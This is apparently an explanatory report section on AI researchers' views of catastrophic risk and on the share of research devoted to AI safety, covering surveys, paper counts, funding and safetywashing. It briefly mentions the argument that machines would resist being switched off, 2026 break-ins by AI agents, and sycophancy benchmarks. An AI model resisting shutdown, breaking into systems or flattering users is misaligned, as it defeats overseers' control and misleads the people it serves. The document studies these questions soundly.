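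Researchers' opinions about existential risk also vary with how well they know the arguments. In a smaller survey of 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's point that machines with very different goals would all have reason to resist being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

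People who favour more safety education take this as a sign that learning the arguments makes researchers more concerned, but researchers who are already concerned may read more about safety. Surveying each person only once can't show which explanation is right. LeCun, at least, knows the arguments well and is not worried. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers surveyed thought that other people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

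In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. In 2016, researchers had expected that automating their own job would take about a century.

The academic researchers were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive progress. Company researchers may know more, since they use unreleased models, but they also work among people who expect fast progress and profit from it. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common either view is. In the much larger UCL survey, people who worked in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worried too much about AI's risks. Most of the respondents in firms probably didn't work for the few companies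 whose employees raised the alarm in 2026.

### Whether researchers want a slower pace

No survey series has tracked researchers' views on how fast AI should progress, the question closest to the events of 2026, but several surveys have asked something similar. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, including 5% who wanted it to be much slower, while 27% preferred the current speed and 39% preferred faster progress. These results, from half a year after the pause letter, show that the thousands of researchers who signed it did not represent the views of most of their colleagues.

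In the UCL survey of mid-2024, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). This doesn't necessarily show a move towards caution, because someone who was happy with the speed of development in 2023 could also reject "as quickly as possible".

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If they were typical of the field, this would be a much larger change than any AI Impacts measured between 2016 and 2023. It would also be plausible, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents and the calls for a slower pace in September. But how well the result reflects the field's views depends on who was invited, how many replied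 and how the question was worded. A sample recruited through a campaign group, for example, could overstate support for slowing or stopping development.

A question about frontier AI also differs from one about AI in general because, as with the pause letter, most researchers could favour stopping frontier work without giving up any of their own. The best test would be for AI Impacts to repeat its 2023 question about pace, with the same wording and the same kind of sample, now that many more researchers have seen what the newest systems can do.

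## How much research went into safety and social effects

Researchers' papers show how they spend their time, which surveys of their opinions don't. Working on one problem leaves less time for others, so choosing a topic is closer to acting on an opinion than answering a survey is. If attitudes to risk changed, the subjects of research should have changed too.

### What the most cited papers valued

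Before 2020, influential papers hardly ever mentioned harm. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every quality the paper presented as desirable. They also recorded how each paper justified its project and whether it discussed possible harm.

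Performance was a value in 96% of the 100 papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Most papers (68%) did not mention any need in society, and only 4% rigorously explained how the research would meet one. One paper discussed possible harm, another mentioned it in passing, and the rest did neither.

Deciding which values a sentence promotes is partly subjective, and two people coding the same paper agreed only moderately. They agreed better on whether a paper discussed harm, and with a result of 98 out of 100, a few mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion. But highly cited papers aren't typical, and the sample stops just before NeurIPS began requiring impact statements.

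### Counts of safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, has made the broadest count of safety research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* finds about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, again about 2%.

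The unchanged 2% is an average over several years, so it hides a rise. Safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, to just over four times its earlier level. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole "more than doubled" in the same years. Safety's annual share of AI research may therefore have grown by a factor of up to about two.

Newer counts cover only the leading conferences but give a figure for each year. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share rose fastest after 2023, from 1.5% that year to 4.0% in 2024.

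The newest figures come from a forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. AI safety made up 0.3% of research at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

### How the definition changes the answer

ETO's staff labelled a set of articles by hand, and ETO trained a program to imitate their decisions. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. This includes research on bias, explaining a system's decisions and coping with unusual data. It usually excludes privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and research agendas. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which shaped much of the field, might not count because it is largely an agenda. A paper on another subject doesn't count just because it has a paragraph on social impact,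 so conference rules can't have inflated the figure much.

Silva used a much narrower definition, limited to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted safety and reliability research in generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities. The results vary by a factor of about six:

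| Research examined | What counted as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Making any AI system work as intended, including without bias | about 2% |
| Ten conferences, 2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| Three conferences, 2026 | Safety of the most advanced systems, and misalignment | 8.3% |
| Generative AI papers from 11 companies and universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, before and after release | 12.5% |

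ETO uses a much broader definition than Silva but finds a lower share, because it divides by a far larger body of research, including all kinds of computer vision and robotics work. The leading conferences and companies are also where people study the newest language models, which raise most of the safety questions.

Even within one study, the count can depend heavily on which papers qualify as safety research. Silva's first pass identified 3,172 possible safety papers. Removing those in which safety was only a side issue cut the total by nearly a third, to 2,182.

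### Growth in numbers and growth in share

The number of safety papers can rise just because the whole field is growing. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers, including 20 about safety, and some years later accepts 4,000, including 80 about safety. The number of safety papers has quadrupled, but their share is still 2%, and a typical researcher is no more likely to work on safety than before.

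Silva counted 318 AI ethics papers among 6,946 conference papers in 2020 and 1,213 among 20,160 in 2025. The number nearly quadrupled, while the share rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%. At the 2020 share, 2025 would have had about 923 ethics papers, so the growth of the conferences explains about two-thirds of the increase.

The same calculation for safety predicts 99 papers in 2025, but there were 1,282. Researchers at these conferences did move towards safety, or at least towards subjects that Silva counts as safety.

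Ethics research kept growing slightly faster than the field across the ten conferences combined, despite ethics researchers' fears of being crowded out, but safety research overtook it in 2025. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, the ethics share fell to 4.2%. The largest topics in ethics research were fairness and discrimination, with 42% of the papers, and privacy and surveillance, with 23%.

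Most safety papers weren't about the catastrophes that Hinton and Bengio described. About 35% were on interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model. Another 19% were on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and 18% were on training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt mainly with deceptive models, methods of controlling them, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. Companies and non-profits publish much of their work on these subjects on their own websites, so counting conference papers underestimates it.

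Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva argues that the field's definition of catastrophe leaves out harm that Black people already suffer. Some of the gap between safety and ethics papers exists because the definition of safety puts most research on social bias in the ethics category. But Silva also found that safety papers rarely used evidence from outside the laboratory, with under 1% drawing on systems in use.

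### People and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research and the rest on subjects such as governance and advocacy. Its estimate for 2025 is 1,100, including 600 in technical research.

The true increase was probably smaller, because the newer method also gives higher estimates for earlier years. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a page on an online wiki, cites annual growth of 21% in technical work and 30% in other work. At those rates, 1,100 people in 2025 would mean about 570 in 2022. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the analysis missed dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work.

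Full-time technical safety researchers are probably still less than 1% of the field, since the University College London survey alone went to nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers.

Safety specialists can't have written most of the recent safety papers alone. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found links to a known safety organisation or funder in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of 954 (16%) from 2026. The search missed some links, but not enough to explain such a large drop. This is some of the best evidence that interest has spread beyond specialists to ordinary researchers.

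The evidence on money is much weaker. *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. But another page of the same wiki, EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, or 20 to 40 times AI safety funding, which implies several hundred million dollars for safety. The same page puts venture capital investment in AI start-ups at $131.5 billion in 2024. On either estimate, investors gave start-ups hundreds of times as much as donors gave safety research.

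That comparison is rough because many start-ups only build products on existing models, and donations exclude what companies spend on their own safety teams. The companies' promises don't reliably indicate that spending. For example, OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never got the share of computing power it was promised.

### What companies publish

Companies' choice of research topics matters more than it used to. In the sample that Birhane and colleagues studied, the share of papers with an author who worked for a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% a decade later.

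Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, about 15% of those companies' generative AI papers. The universities in the study published 795, about 12% of theirs. These percentages assume that the study's table excludes safety papers from its larger totals, because the figures add up only that way.

The companies were at least as interested in safety as the universities, but they concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes questions about products in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, or copyright. Academics had come to do almost all the research on bias.

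Companies have reasons to avoid publishing on these questions, since evidence that a chatbot harms its users could hurt sales or help someone sue. Outsiders can't easily do the research because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. Some of the missing research may exist inside the companies, unpublished. Strauss and colleagues may also have missed relevant papers, because they searched titles and abstracts for keywords.

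Companies are also selective about which test results they publish. Stanford HAI reports that almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on tests of ability, but that testing for responsible AI, though increasing, has not kept up.

### How often ethics and safety papers refer to each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety and found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Most of the rest mentioned it only in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of all the papers as disengaged, meaning that they neither discussed the other field's positions in depth nor combined the two fields' ideas.

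Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without examining how they fit together, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack. A language model classified the papers, and its first scores agreed only modestly with those of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. Agreement improved after the two researchers read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure may overstate the model's reliability. The count for the large disengaged group is more reliable than the counts for the smaller groups.

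Safety and ethics research overlap most often on the subject of human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should follow. None of the 59 connecting papers was about making models resist attacks, but about a fifth of the disengaged papers were.

Co-authorship gives a similar picture. Roytburg and Miller counted the steps from one co-author to the next needed to link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Five steps were enough for 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. They also emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. That is only slightly more than the 53% with shuffled labels, because a few prolific authors connect most groups in a network like this.

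### Safetywashing

A larger problem for the counts is that some "safety" research may mainly make models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, so the criticism came from people who wanted more safety research.

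The researchers gave 26 chat models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean exactly the same order, 0% would mean no relation, and a negative figure would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe.

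| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting tricks that people write to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
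| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests were barely distinguishable from them. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability. A company could improve its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model.

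Sometimes the problem is the way a test calculates its score. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose one model always gives 50% confidence and is right half the time, while another always gives 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second does better on the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better. It gets about 0.09 and the first gets 0.25, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

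Ren and colleagues offer three explanations for safetywashing. It can happen without any intention to impress, because people assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety. It can also be an attempt to impress, by companies that want to look responsible or by academics who describe their projects in whatever terms a funder likes.

The main reply is that safety and capability are hard to separate. A model that understands instructions better will cause fewer accidents, and learning from human feedback made chatbots both more useful and less likely to give harmful answers. Ren and colleagues accept that the two overlap, but argue that if a problem will shrink anyway as models improve, safety researchers should work on one that won't. That is reasonable when the improvement is certain, but riskier when a model might do serious damage first.

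A test that tracks capability across different models can still be useful for comparing two methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues agree, but say researchers and companies tend to forget such restrictions once a test becomes popular.

Safetywashing can't explain most of the growth in safety papers at conferences. Ren and colleagues didn't examine interpretability, the largest category in Silva's count. They were most critical of tests for alignment and for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Silva found 511 papers on alignment training and scalable oversight between 2020 and 2025. Even if all of them had appeared in 2025 and none had really been about safety, the other 771 safety papers from that year would still be 3.8% of that year's total, nearly eight times the share in 2020.

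### Why researchers write safety papers

These counts don't show why researchers chose the subject. Those who study how people trick chatbots may fear a catastrophe, work for a company that wants to keep its product out of the news, or find the subject convenient because anyone with access to a chatbot can try to trick it. The jump between 2023 and 2024 is consistent with all of these explanations. It followed the warnings from Hinton and Bengio as well as the release of ChatGPT and of models that universities could download and inspect.

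Money from safety donors is probably not the main reason. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 120 (about 5%) acknowledge Open Philanthropy, by far the most common of the philanthropic funders tracked in the forum post. But companies and governments also fund safety research, and working on a fashionable subject can help a young researcher get a job even without a grant.

Researchers' opinions also seem to have changed well before their research did. In 2023, 70% of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts wanted safety research to have more priority, but 1.5% of the papers in Silva's count were about safety. Many of those surveyed presumably wanted more safety research without planning to do it themselves. But a count of papers can also miss researchers who acted on their concern by abandoning a project that looked dangerous, because they had nothing to publish.
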